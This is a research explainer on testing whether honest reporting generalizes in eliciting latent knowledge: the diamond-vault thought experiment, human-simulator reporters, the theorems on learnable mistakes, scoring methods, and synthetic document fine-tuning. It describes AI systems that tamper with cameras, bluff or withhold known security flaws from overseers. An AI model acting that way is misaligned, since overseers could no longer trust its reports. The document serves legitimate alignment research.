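# Building knowledge gaps between a model and its labelers to test whether honest reporting generalizes

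## Why the test needs a model that knows more than its labelers

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a machine-learning model to report what it knows about things its overseers cannot check. The problem comes from how developers train models to answer questions. Labelers, who may be people, other models or simple rules, answer a set of training questions, and training adjusts the model until its answers match theirs. Labelers can supply only what they believe. A model that scores well may therefore have learned to report what it knows, or to report what its labelers would believe. Both behaviors produce the same answers wherever the labelers are right.

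An experiment that tells the habits apart needs a knowledge gap, which is a set of questions that the model can answer correctly and the labelers cannot. It also needs an answer key, which the experimenter keeps away from the labelers and out of the training data. The gaps that people worry about most tend to come without a key. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) points out that where human experts really struggle, experimenters have no ground truth to measure progress against. So researchers build gaps on purpose and try to make them resemble the worrying case. A thought experiment about a vault illustrates that case.

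### The vault and its reporter

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building that protects a diamond from thieves. A camera watches the room, and an AI system operates the building's many actuators, which work in combinations too complicated for a person to follow. At the system's core is a predictor, which takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera would record if the system took those actions. People judge how good the predicted footage looks, and a second model learns to predict their judgments. The system then searches for action sequences whose predicted footage gets a high score from the second model.

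A strong enough search may find a sequence of actions that keeps the diamond on its pedestal. It may equally find one that lets the diamond be taken and feeds the camera a false picture, or one that leaves a convincing fake behind. All three score the same because people are judging the footage. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them, since a sufficiently sophisticated plan could get around those too.

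Suppose a predictor correctly predicts that a camera will show a diamond because a thief is about to tamper with the camera. Its computation must then take the tampering into account. In that sense the predictor "knows" that the diamond is gone, and an overseer who could extract this one fact would not need to understand how the theft worked.

To get the fact out, developers use a reporter, meaning anything trained to answer questions from a predictor's internal state. In the vault, the reporter is a second output attached to the predictor's network. It shares the predictor's internal computation and answers plain questions, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. A reporter can also be a probe (a small classifier that reads the network's internal activations), a separate model, or the predictor itself after further training.

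Training a reporter requires labels, and people can reliably label only scenes they understand. The obvious plan is to let a weak AI run the vault at first. Its attempts at tampering would be clumsy enough for anyone watching to spot, so labelers could confidently answer every question about the footage. Developers would train the reporter on those answers and hope it kept answering correctly once a stronger AI took over and labelers could no longer understand the footage.

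### Two reporters with the same training loss

To show how this plan can fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables that point to it. The two nets can have different variables. A person might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space.

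One possible reporter, the direct translator, converts the state that the predictor has inferred into the person's terms. It searches the points in space for the diamond and works out which of the person's options that location falls under, which gives the answer a person should believe. Another possible reporter, the human simulator, takes only the footage and the action sequence from the predictor and computes what a person who saw them would conclude.

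A little notation makes the tie between them plain. Let $x$ be a scene and $q$ a question about it. Let $k(x,q)$ be the answer that follows from the predictor's knowledge and $h(x,q)$ the labeler's answer. Training looks for a reporter $r$ that makes the total penalty for mismatches small:

$$L(r) = \sum_{(x,q)\in T} \ell\big(r(x,q),\,h(x,q)\big)$$

Here $T$ is the training set and $\ell$ is the penalty on a single question. The direct translator is $r=k$ and the human simulator is $r=h$. The developers chose $T$ so that labelers would be right on all of it, and the predictor is right about these easy scenes too, so $k=h$ throughout $T$ and $L(k)=L(h)$. The two losses stay equal even if the developers collect more questions of the same kind.

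A labeling mistake can make training favor the wrong reporter. If a labeler errs in a way that a model could predict, training penalizes the direct translator for giving the right answer but doesn't penalize the human simulator, which reproduces the error. How many such errors training can tolerate depends on how quickly it finds the honest reporter. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if 10,000 examples were enough to find it, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would do no harm.

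The two reporters can give different answers outside $T$. *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center, which also published the vault report, describes two worlds with identical footage. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has hacked the camera and taken it. Asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the human simulator answers yes in both worlds, while the direct translator answers yes in the safe world and no in the other. No label from a person watching the footage could reward that "no", because the theft does not affect what the labeler sees. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the same point in causal terms before presenting its impossibility theorems.

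Honest reporting and predicting what people will say get the same training loss, so the outcome depends on which one training tends to find first. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (Christiano, 2021) calls the first the "intended policy" and the second the "instrumental policy". The optimistic view, which Christiano had heard in many conversations with machine-learning researchers over seven years, is that some simple mapping translates a model's picture of the world into ordinary language, and that training will find it. But predicting what people will say is also natural to learn, and it may be easier for a model whose main task already involves predicting people, because the model can reuse the same machinery.

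Complexity can also favor either honesty or human simulation. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, whereas a direct translator needs only a dictionary between two sets of concepts. That favors honesty as long as the dictionary is short. But the dictionary may grow as the predictor gets larger, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. A predictor that describes a room in terms of atoms or fields is much harder to translate than one that describes it in terms of rigid bodies. Once the dictionary is more complex than the model of human reasoning, the human simulator becomes the simpler solution. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that neural networks fit simple functions earlier in training than complicated ones. This favors honesty only while direct translation is simpler, and nobody knows at what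 point that stops being true for a real model.

The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for training methods that would favor the direct translator, and received 197 proposals. It sorted about 90% of them into families and gave a counterexample to each family. One family proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because the human simulator gives the same answer in both of the worlds above. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick among stories that a person would find believable. Its answers vary a great deal but contain no information about the theft.

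Counterexamples like this one show that a method fails in some conceivable world, but we need experiments to learn how often real networks, trained in the usual way, end up as one kind of reporter or the other.

### A test with French

Five months before the vault report, *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (Christiano, 2021) sketched such an experiment for the language models of the day. It starts with a model like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which learned to predict the next word in English and French text but saw no large collection of translations. Researchers then train the model to answer questions in English about French sentences. Some questions ask why a certain phrase would have been a grammatical error in the sentence. Others ask what a word such as "défendre" means there, or whether the writer seems angry or sad.

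The overseers in this story speak no French. They can check grammar in a textbook and definitions in a dictionary, but for tone they have nothing to go on beyond the literal meanings. So they train the model on grammar and definitions, and the question is what it does with tone. Christiano drew the situation as a grid, shown here with a middle row that he added in a second step:

| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
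|---|---|---|---|
| Model uses the knowledge to predict text | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Model gives plausible answers | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Model gives accurate answers | ✓ | ✓ | ? |

A tick marks something that training has selected for. The open cell is the knowledge gap, where the model knows something its labelers don't. The experiment tests whether training on the other cells leads the model to report honestly in this one too.

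Bilingual speakers can check the model's answers here, whereas no one can in the vault example. During training they supply answers only about grammar and definitions, and at test time they judge the model's answers about tone. This is a form of sandwiching, in which the model knows more than its labelers but less than the experts. Tone may be harder than grammar, so comparing scores across subjects could mislead. Christiano therefore prefers to test on one subject, such as grammar, and compare a model that was trained on it with one that was not.

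He listed other ways to define the columns. Developers could supervise German and Spanish and test on French, supervise sentences at a first-grade to eighth-grade reading level and test at college level, or supervise fiction and news and test on informal dialogue. He wanted three to five columns in each case. Machine-learning systems usually generalize better from a thousand varied categories than from three, but he thought the eventual problem would offer only a few real jumps in difficulty. People answer some questions at once, others after careful thought, and others only with an analysis thorough enough to catch the mistakes that careful people make. A reporter would have to generalize from those few levels to questions that people never get right.

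The top row of the grid separates two kinds of failure. A model might answer badly on tone because it has no grasp of tone in French. That would be a failure of capability and would teach little about honesty. Or it might use tone well when predicting the next word but still give bad answers when asked about it. Christiano calls this a failure of motive, because the model has the knowledge but the way it learned to report on grammar and definitions did not carry over to tone. By choosing subjects in which the model already predicts well, the experimenter can attribute bad answers to motive. This choice also weakens the common reply that a stronger model would generalize better, since the capability has already generalized in these subjects.

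In practice the separation is less clean than the ticks suggest. A model can understand tone to varying degrees. Also, a model trained on correct answers about tone learns not only honesty but also what the questioners mean by "tone", and perhaps some French. Part of any difference between the supervised and unsupervised models will come from what else the supervised model learned.

A failure of motive can also take forms other than human simulation. Christiano expected to see more mundane failures first, and he thought they were worth studying in their own right. He did not expect the instrumental policy to appear in systems like GPT-3. If models did generalize well, he would conclude that the instrumental policy was the main remaining reason for pessimism.

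### Training for plausible answers

Christiano guessed that the basic experiment, training on two categories and testing on the third, would not work. He had more hope for a version that included the middle row of the grid. An overseer who cannot judge the tone of a French sentence still knows what an answer about tone looks like. If the question is whether the writer is angry or sad, saying that the word "fin" makes sadness more likely is the right kind of answer, even if it is false, while saying that "en colère" means "angry" is the wrong kind. Overseers can reward the right kind of answer and add consistency checks, such as comparing the claimed tone with the sentence's literal meaning or asking about the same construction in several contexts.

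This training removes models that behave erratically when the subject changes, leaving those that tell the truth about tone and those that make up convincing answers. Because training has already made the models answer truthfully about grammar and definitions, Christiano thought it fairly plausible that telling the truth about everything would be the easiest remaining behavior to learn.

These checks are limited because overseers can build them only from what they understand, which is exactly what a human simulator models. Each added check makes careless bluffing harder, but a reporter that computes what the overseers would find convincing can in principle also compute what would pass the checks. In the vault report, Christiano and colleagues considered the same idea and suspected that some cheating strategy always exists, and that in bad cases it takes less computation than honest translation,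 though they called their own argument far from watertight. Plausibility training may well help, but it also teaches failing models to look like successful ones, so an experimenter who uses it needs an answer key even more.

Christiano's gut feeling was that the translation task had about a 50% chance of a strong positive result. He thought that models that learned to bluff convincingly and never became honest would trouble the most optimistic researchers, and that honest answers in held-out subjects should eventually make pessimists "lighten up".

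### What the model has already read

His biggest concern about the design was that French is too familiar. Before fine-tuning, a language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of human text, in which truthful explanations of French sentences are much more common than convincing nonsense about them. A model that answers honestly about tone might therefore be repeating a pattern it learned in pretraining, and the training on grammar and definitions might have done little more than elicit that pattern. No such pattern exists for questions that no human can answer, so success in French might not extend to those questions, where it would begin to matter.

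In an earlier essay, *Unsupervised translation as a safety problem*, Christiano (2020) imagined a model fluent in English and Klingon in a world where no person speaks both. He observed that most of what a model like GPT-3 knows came from some human, so a developer could in principle hire someone who knows it. Later models would produce their own knowledge by searching over plans or by writing code and learning what works, and no contractor, however expert, would have that knowledge.

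In the vault report, Christiano and colleagues consider taking labels from a person who secretly operates the vault and so understands the tampering better than any observer. They conclude that this does not rule out bad reporters, because a reporter could match the operator's labels too by simulating a better-informed human. Likewise, a model that has read bilingual authors can simulate one. The simulated bilingual and a direct translator would agree on the tone of a French sentence, so bilingual judges would pass both.

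Failure on the French test is therefore more informative than success. If a model fails on tone even with help from pretraining, that suggests it would also fail on harder cases. Success would not show whether the model would report a fact that no person has ever written down.

Christiano thought the best remedy was to use subjects that pretraining did not cover, such as a model that plays StarCraft and explains its play without having read about the game. He was content to leave this until the French test had given positive results. A lesser concern was that dividing knowledge into grammar, definitions and tone may be quite different from dividing it into what people can and cannot answer. If that proved serious, he suggested holding out harder reading levels, or technical language that most bilingual people do not know either.

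Later designs build the gap in other ways and differ in how much of the worry about pretraining they remove. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, address it most directly by fine-tuning a model on facts about invented people that no labeler or other model could have read. Synthetic worlds similarly contain hidden variables whose values the experimenter records but the labelers never see. Other researchers use ordinary facts and a weaker labeler, training a strong model on a weaker model's answers. Harris and colleagues note that the strong model avoids some of the weaker model's errors and copies others. Mallen and colleagues make the labels wrong by a fixed rule, so that a model learns to give systematically false answers when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt and true ones when the name is "Alice". Finke (2026),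 in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, trains models to find security flaws in code and withhold them when the overseer seems not to know the answer. Narrow domains such as Go, where models already outperform people and their knowledge did not come from human text, are closest to the StarCraft suggestion.

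## Conditions a knowledge gap must meet, and how results are scored

Any of these designs can tell honest reporting from human simulation only if five conditions hold:

1. The model knows the answers to the questions in the gap.
2. The labelers do not.
3. The labelers' errors follow a pattern that a model could learn to predict.
4. The experimenter holds an answer key.
5. The reporter never trains on that key.

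### Checking the conditions

A model that gives a wrong answer may still be honest if it never knew the right one, so the experimenter needs separate evidence that the model has the knowledge. One way to get it is to ask the model when nothing pushes it toward a false answer. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog use this check for part of a collection of about 200,000 labeled examples from eight families of models. They take the model's reply in this neutral setting as its belief, then apply pressure and see whether the model contradicts itself. The check assumes that the neutral reply is honest. A human simulator would give the labelers' answer both times, so the experimenter would see no contradiction.

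Another way to estimate what the model knows is to train a second copy of it on correct answers and test that copy on questions it has not seen. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use the copy's score as a rough measure of everything the strong model knows. The measure is rough because the extra training can also teach the copy things that the original did not know.

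Experimenters also have to measure how much the labelers don't know. If the labelers are right on 990 of 1,000 questions, the two habits give different answers on only ten, so each of those questions moves the score by ten percentage points.

If the labelers' errors are random, they average out with enough labels, and the model gives the correct answer whether it reports its own knowledge or acts as a human simulator, predicting the labelers' most likely reply. Burns and colleagues tested the opposite extreme, making the weak labeler's errors easy to predict by writing its verdict into every prompt. In most cases the strong model was then hardly more accurate than the labeler.

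Errors in the answer key lower an honest reporter's score. Suppose the labelers miss 100 of 1,000 questions, and the key is wrong on ten others that they answered correctly. The experimenter will count 110 disagreements between the labelers and the key. A reporter that always knew and told the truth would be marked wrong on ten of them and score 91%, while a perfect human simulator would score zero. Keys written by human experts can contain such errors, especially on hard questions. Experimenters who invent the facts themselves mostly avoid them.

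It is easy to keep the answer key out of the training data, but the key can also leak in through the experimenter's choices. Burns and colleagues compared their methods against the true answers many times during development, though they kept their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of the language tasks out of these comparisons. They also measured the effect of a small leak by stopping training at the step where accuracy on the true answers peaked. On language tasks, this let the strong model recover an extra 15 percentage points of the accuracy gap between its supervisor and a copy of the strong model trained on correct answers. They call this cheating and do not count it as a method.

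An even smaller leak appears in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026). They test ways of getting true answers from a model using either no labels or labels for easier tasks only, and they score the results on a held-out test set. A probe trained without labels produces a scale but doesn't show which end means "true", so they use whichever direction scores better. That choice passes one bit of information from the answer key to the reporter. On a set of yes/no questions where the labelers got every answer wrong, one bit can turn a score of 0% into 100%, so an honesty test has to fix the direction using other questions.

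### Sandwiching

The French test in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* uses sandwiching, a term Cotra (2021) introduced in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Cotra had noticed that GPT-3 seemed to have learned more about illness than the strangers one might ask on Reddit, yet tended to answer like one of them. She wanted to find a way for people less capable than the model to reproduce the judgments of experts more capable than it.

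She gave three examples. In the first, expert software engineers train a model to write short functions, and then people who cannot code try to bring a model to the same level. In the second, economists or physicists train a model to answer long questions in their field, and people who know very little about it try to match the result. In the third, the experts are fluent in English and French, and the others know only one of the languages and have at most a dictionary for the other.

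The expert-trained model is the standard for comparison. It must be separate from the model that learns from the non-experts, and nothing the experts produced can be used to train that second model. Otherwise, the non-experts would not be its only supervisors.

Cotra wanted the less capable group to have plenty of help, such as models that explain technical terms or a procedure that splits a hard problem among many people. Honesty tests usually start without such help, because better-informed labelers make fewer errors, which leaves fewer questions for comparing the two habits.

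A follow-up post from the same year set out criteria for choosing a sandwiching project. The project needs an aligned metric, meaning a trustworthy way to tell whether the answers are good, and a model that can do better than its labelers. It also needs headroom, meaning that ordinary training on the labelers' feedback should leave the model well short of what it could do, mainly because the feedback rewards the wrong thing. In the strongest version of this criterion, even a more capable model trained the same way would do no better.

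The metric and the model's advantage correspond to conditions in the list above. Headroom matters to people developing better training methods, because they need a baseline they can improve on. A test of honesty doesn't need headroom, because finding that plain training on flawed labels already produces honest answers would itself be an encouraging result.

The post's main example is question answering on long documents. The model reads a document that nearly fills its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, while each labeler sees only about 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. In the post's ratings, the design scores 5 out of 5 for its metric, because people who read the whole document can grade the answers, but only 3 for the model's advantage and 2 for headroom. Good questions are hard to find because supervision may be too easy if a single passage contains the answer,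 and the models of 2021 might have failed too if the answer must be pieced together from many passages.

The criteria do not cover whether the labelers' errors are predictable, but the long-document design shows why this needs its own condition. Suppose a 10,000-token document consists of 50 snippets of 200 tokens, and only one mentions a fire. Each labeler must say whether the document mentions a fire, but sees only one random snippet. Labelers answer "no" unless their snippet mentions the fire, so 49 out of 50 are wrong. A model trained to match them does best by answering "no", even though it has read about the fire and cannot know which snippet any labeler saw.

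Suppose the labelers read the whole document but answer one question in ten wrong, at random. The best prediction of their answer is still the true one. On yes/no questions, a model would match the labelers more often by giving false answers only if it could recognize a kind of question that they get wrong more than half the time.

### Learnable mistakes and two theorems

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Friedl, Ward and colleagues, turns this idea into a definition using causal influence diagrams. These diagrams connect variables with arrows, as Bayes nets do, but some nodes represent an agent's decisions and others represent the reward those decisions earn.

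The running example is an AI weather reporter that receives a question and a report with measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and gives an answer. The developers can check an answer about temperature against the report and reward it if it is right. They can't do this for sunshine because nobody has recorded it. Sunshine is therefore latent for the developers, and the causal diagram has no arrow from it to the reward. The reporter can still make a good guess at sunshine because it influences the measurements.

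People can know less than the model even when they receive the same data. In another of the paper's examples, a drone streams its laser measurements to a human operator, who can't interpret the cloud of points, while the drone's AI uses it to estimate the sizes and distances of objects.

The theorems depend on three more definitions. An agent is robustly capable if it acts optimally under every change in its environment. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", and the agent is rewarded for correctly reporting the actual wind. Once a robustly capable agent learns of the fault, it will stop quoting the gauge and rely on the other measurements or on how windy it usually is. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. For example, a football referee who trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time will sometimes make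 an honest call that is wrong.

Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations are enough to settle the question. An answer key records only the truth, so a score against it measures honesty only on questions where the model was in a position to know the answer.

They then add an evaluator, who gives a reward of 1 when the agent's answer matches the evaluator's own best guess and 0 otherwise. Let $Y$ be the true value of the variable in the question, $E$ the evaluator's answer, and $o$ everything the agent observes, including the question. The evaluator makes a learnable mistake if, for some question in training,

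$$\arg\max_y P(E=y\mid o)\;\neq\;\arg\max_y P(Y=y\mid o)$$

The left side is the best prediction of what the evaluator will say ("no" in the document example), and the right side is the best estimate of the truth ("yes" in that example).

By Theorem 5.1, if training contains such mistakes, every robustly capable agent simulates the evaluator. Suppose the weather reporter's developers judge sunshine by temperature alone, so they call every cold day overcast. On a cold, dry, still day, the agent puts the chance of sunshine at 90%, but it can also predict that the developers will accept only "overcast". The false answer earns 1 and the honest one earns 0, so an agent that always takes the optimal action gives the false answer. The same reasoning applies to any learnable mistake.

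The theorem shows that an agent rewarded for matching the evaluator will do so, which may seem tautological, but it also shows that the agent is dishonest rather than mistaken. Richens and Everitt showed earlier that, under fairly general conditions, an agent can adapt this well only if it has learned the causal structure of its environment. The agent therefore has an accurate estimate of the sunshine when it answers "overcast".

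Theorem 5.2 covers the case where the developers make no mistakes in training. Suppose they train only on summer reports from a place where warm days are always sunny and cool days are always overcast, so judging by temperature always gives the right answer. An agent that tries to state the truth and an agent that tries to match the developers' judgments will behave identically all summer, and both will earn the full reward. In winter, cold days can be sunny, and on those days the two agents will give different reports. If the training method selects only on training performance, it may produce either agent.

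To prove this, Friedl and colleagues need only show that a fully capable simulator exists and that nothing in training disfavors it. They do not estimate how likely training is to produce one. The theorem rules out only methods that are certain to produce honest agents, so a method that produced them in 99 runs out of 100 would be consistent with it.

### What the assumptions leave open

No real model is optimal under every change in its environment, and real training stops after a limited amount of data. Burns and colleagues note that unlimited training on a supervisor's labels should end in perfect imitation, but in their experiments larger models copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller models did. The penalty for honesty can also be very small. If one training question in 1,000 contains a learnable mistake, an honest reporter gives up 0.1% of the available reward. An optimal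 agent would collect that reward, but only experiments can show whether gradient descent would find the more complicated behavior needed to do so.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, so that "sunshine" means the same thing to both. This leaves out the part of the vault story in which the predictor represents the world as points in space while people think in terms of diamonds and robbers. The theorems hold even without that difficulty, so the assumption does not make them any less worrying. But most experiments make the same assumption. A yes/no question about a plain fact has an obvious translation, so honest answers to such questions do not show that a model could report knowledge for which people have no words.

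Indifference is an idealization too. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent if, for all the developers know, it might produce either agent. Real training favors some solutions over others, partly because of the text the network was already trained on. The theorem also covers only training that depends on the agent's behavior, so it does not directly apply to a method that rewards or penalizes what happens inside the network. The theorems don't determine which of the permitted solutions a given training method finds, but experiments can measure this.

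### Errors in training and errors only at test

The two theorems correspond to two kinds of experiment. In one kind, the training labels contain errors that the model can learn. Training rewards copying these errors, so a model that stays honest does so despite its training, perhaps because the errors are rare or hard to fit.

In the other kind, every training label is correct and the labelers would make mistakes only on the test questions, as in the French test. The result depends on which habit training favors. This is closer to what a careful developer would do, but the test questions differ from the training questions, and a model may do badly on them simply because they are unfamiliar.

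*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) has a way of separating these causes, for reward models, which learn to predict which of two responses people prefer. Let $A(m,T)$ be the accuracy of model $m$ on test domain $T$. One model trains on correct labels from $T$ itself, another on correct labels from a different domain $S$, and a third on a weak model's labels from $S$. The shortfall of the third model splits into two parts:

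$$\underbrace{A(m_T^{\text{true}},T)-A(m_S^{\text{true}},T)}_{\text{change of domain}}+\underbrace{A(m_S^{\text{true}},T)-A(m_S^{\text{weak}},T)}_{\text{weak labels}}$$

With ordinary training on weak labels, the average shortfall was 6.37 points, but the weak labels accounted for only 1.15 of those points. Without the middle model, an experimenter could have attributed the whole shortfall to the labels.

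The split helps less when all the training labels are correct. The second and third models are then the same, so the whole shortfall is counted as an effect of the change of domain, including any part due to human simulation. To find that part, the experimenter has to look at which questions the model gets wrong. A model confused by unfamiliar questions should do badly whether or not the labelers would have been right, while a human simulator fails only where the labelers would have been wrong.

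### Scoring the disagreement set

The disagreement set consists of the test questions on which the labelers' answer differs from the answer key. For example, a test might have 1,000 yes/no questions, of which the labelers get 100 wrong. The table gives the expected scores of several hypothetical reporters on this test.

| Reporter | All 1,000 questions | 900 the labelers get right | 100 the labelers miss |
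|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect human simulator | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Direct translator, model right 92% of the time | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Direct translator, model right 88% of the time | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Half simulator, half 92% translator | 91% | 96% | 46% |
| Knows what the labelers know, guesses otherwise | 95% | 100% | 50% |
| Guesses everywhere | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The perfect simulator and the 92% translator are 92 points apart on the disagreement set but only two points apart on all 1,000 questions, a difference that could easily come from the choice of questions. The disagreement set is only a tenth of the test, so getting every question in it wrong lowers overall accuracy by only ten points. Overall accuracy can even rank the simulator above an honest reporter, as it does when the reporter's model is right 88% of the time.

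A score near zero on the disagreement set is strong evidence that the reporter is simulating the labelers, because an ignorant reporter would get about half of the yes/no questions right. A score near 50% has several possible explanations. The reporter might be honest about some topics and simulate the labelers on others. It might know no more than the labelers and guess. If the score is an average over several training runs, half of the runs may have produced translators and half simulators. With only 100 questions, the 46% and 50% in the table are too close to tell apart.

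The column for questions the labelers get right rules out a reporter that guesses everywhere. Looking at each run separately shows whether an average combines two kinds of model. Breaking the scores down by topic, or asking the same question in several wordings, can help distinguish a mixture of habits from guessing, because guesses are less likely to be consistent.

Questions with more than two possible answers also help distinguish a model that simulates the labelers from one that is confused. On a yes/no question in the disagreement set, the only wrong answer is the labelers' answer. With four choices, a simulator picks the labelers' answer, while a confused model spreads its mistakes over all three wrong answers.

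People and models also tend to find the same questions hard. A model that is right 92% of the time overall might be right on only 60% of the questions that the labelers miss and on about 96% of the rest. Even if it always reported what it believed, it would score only 60% on the disagreement set. The experimenter therefore needs to find out what the model could have scored on those questions, by training a copy on correct answers or checking its knowledge in some other way.

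Burns and colleagues score imitation by how often the strong model agrees with its weak supervisor, and they report agreement separately for the questions that the supervisor gets right and wrong. With ordinary training, total agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which they take as a sign that the strong model was copying errors. In the example above, a translator that is right with probability $a$ on every question agrees with the labelers at a rate of

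$$0.9a+0.1(1-a)=0.1+0.8a$$

which cannot exceed 90%, the labelers' own accuracy. Higher agreement does point to copying if the model's mistakes are independent of the labelers'. If both struggle with the same questions, though, an honest model can exceed 90% as well. The reporter in the table that guesses where the labelers are wrong agrees with them 95% of the time.

Scoring answers against a second key, which records what a habit other than honest reporting would produce, can also help. Canavan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, pairs of solutions to math problems, one correct and one incorrect, with a prompt in which a character agreed with one of the two at random. A method that always follows the character will score 50% against the truth, as if it were guessing, but 100% against the character's opinions. In another data set, made up of political statements,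 the task was to judge either factual accuracy or political leaning, and most methods picked up political leaning even when the prompt asked for factual accuracy. None of the methods they tried was reliable when some other feature stood out more to the model than truth did.

### Performance gap recovered

Many experiments report a single number instead, the performance gap recovered (PGR), which Burns and colleagues introduced:

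$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

The floor is the weak labeler's accuracy, the ceiling is the accuracy of a strong model trained on correct answers, and the student is the strong model trained on the labeler's answers. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the student's accuracy minus the floor, divided by the ceiling minus the floor. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its labeler, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same formula.

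The PGR becomes unstable when the floor and ceiling are close. With a floor of 90% and a ceiling of 92%, as in the example above, a one-point error in the student's accuracy changes the PGR by 0.5. With a floor of 60% and the same ceiling, it changes the PGR by about 0.03. Students can also exceed the ceiling. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, students trained with a method called ANCHOR scored on average 0.11 points higher than models trained on correct labels from the same domain.

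PGRs are also hard to compare across gaps of different sizes. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image-recognition network with an accuracy of 56.6%, to label pictures for two stronger vision models. The weaker of the two had a ceiling of 63.7% and reached 60.7%, recovering 4.1 of 7.1 points, for a PGR of 58%. The stronger one had a ceiling of 74.9% and reached 64.2%. It gained 7.6 points, almost twice as many, but its PGR was only 42% because it had 18.3 points to recover. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) also describes PGR as high when the supervisor is close to the student's ceiling and limited when it is far behind. Some of that drop may be real, since a much weaker supervisor gives worse labels, but we can't determine how much from the ratio alone.

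A perfect human simulator can also get a high PGR. Suppose that 60 of the labelers' 100 errors are random slips and 40 are systematic, and that the ceiling is 100%. A model that predicts the labelers' most likely answer will correct all 60 slips, because slips are unlikely on any given question, and reproduce all 40 systematic errors. Its overall accuracy is 96%, so its PGR is 0.6. It also scores 60% on the disagreement set, even though it gets every question wrong that the labelers systematically get wrong. Having several labelers answer each question independently would separate the two kinds of error, because random slips seldom repeat across labelers. The experimenter could then score the 40 systematic errors separately, and the simulator would get 0% on them.

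## Fine-tuning private facts into a model and checking that it believes them

The most direct way to build a knowledge gap is to invent a fact and teach it to a model. The experimenter knows the correct answer, but labelers can't know it unless they are told. No author in the pretraining data wrote about the fact either, so the model can't answer correctly by imitating someone who knew it.

The hard part is showing that the model knows the fact, because a network can repeat a sentence from its training data without using the information in any other context. Researchers say a model "believes" an implanted fact when it behaves as though the fact were true, and most of the work on this design goes into testing how far that behavior extends.

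### From an invented fact to a trained model

Suppose an experimenter invents a ferry company, the Calder Line, whose boats do not sail on Tuesdays. Labelers have never heard of it and assume that every ferry company sails daily, an error the model can learn. Asked whether a traveler can take the Calder Line on a Tuesday, a direct translator answers no and a human simulator answers yes.

The usual way to teach such a fact is synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which trains a model on thousands of machine-written documents that treat the fact as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, use this procedure:

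1. Write several paragraphs about a world in which the fact holds. For the ferry, they might explain why the company dropped its Tuesday sailings and how islanders cope. This background settles questions that a bare sentence leaves open.
2. Have a language model list types of documents, think of ideas for each type, write the documents and revise each one. The ferry might turn up in a timetable, a complaint to a newspaper and a hotel's directions for guests, some of which state the fact while others take it for granted.
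3. Put the same short tag at the start of every document and add an equal number of ordinary web pages. Then train the model to predict the text of all of them, leaving the tag itself out of the training loss.
4. Test the model on questions and tasks that look nothing like the documents.

Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each for every fact, at a cost of roughly $80. Belief usually appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Revising the documents to state the fact more clearly and contradict each other less helped a lot, while making them look more realistic mattered much less.

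The variety of the documents also mattered. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the same background text. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse on questions several steps removed from the fact. A recall test alone therefore cannot show whether a model can use a fact or has only memorized a paragraph.

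The tag and the web pages greatly reduced how often the model brought up its private fact where it wasn't relevant, but did not eliminate such mentions. Without these precautions, a model trained on documents about one drug's approval may bring up that drug when a user asks about careers in health policy. This would spoil a test of honesty, because a model that mentions its private fact at every opportunity will look honest whatever its labelers have taught it.

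### Question-answer pairs and edited weights

An experimenter could instead train the model on questions about the Calder Line paired with correct answers. Slocum and colleagues trained models on conversations in which an assistant asserts the fact being implanted. These conversations worked less well than documents when only the assistant's words counted toward the training loss, as is standard in chat training, but were as effective as documents when the user's words counted too.

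Very short question-and-answer pairs do worse. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, added them to a related kind of training and found that the model's belief in the facts did not increase. The model did not learn to use the facts in larger tasks, which they attribute to the short answers containing no reasoning.

A more basic problem with using question-answer pairs in a test of honesty is that they train the model to report the same facts the experimenter will later test it on. If the model then answers correctly about Tuesday ferries, it may only be repeating a practiced answer. When the model is its own reporter, the pairs also break the rule that the reporter never trains on the answer key. Documents contain the key too, but the model can learn the fact from them without practicing an answer to a user's question.

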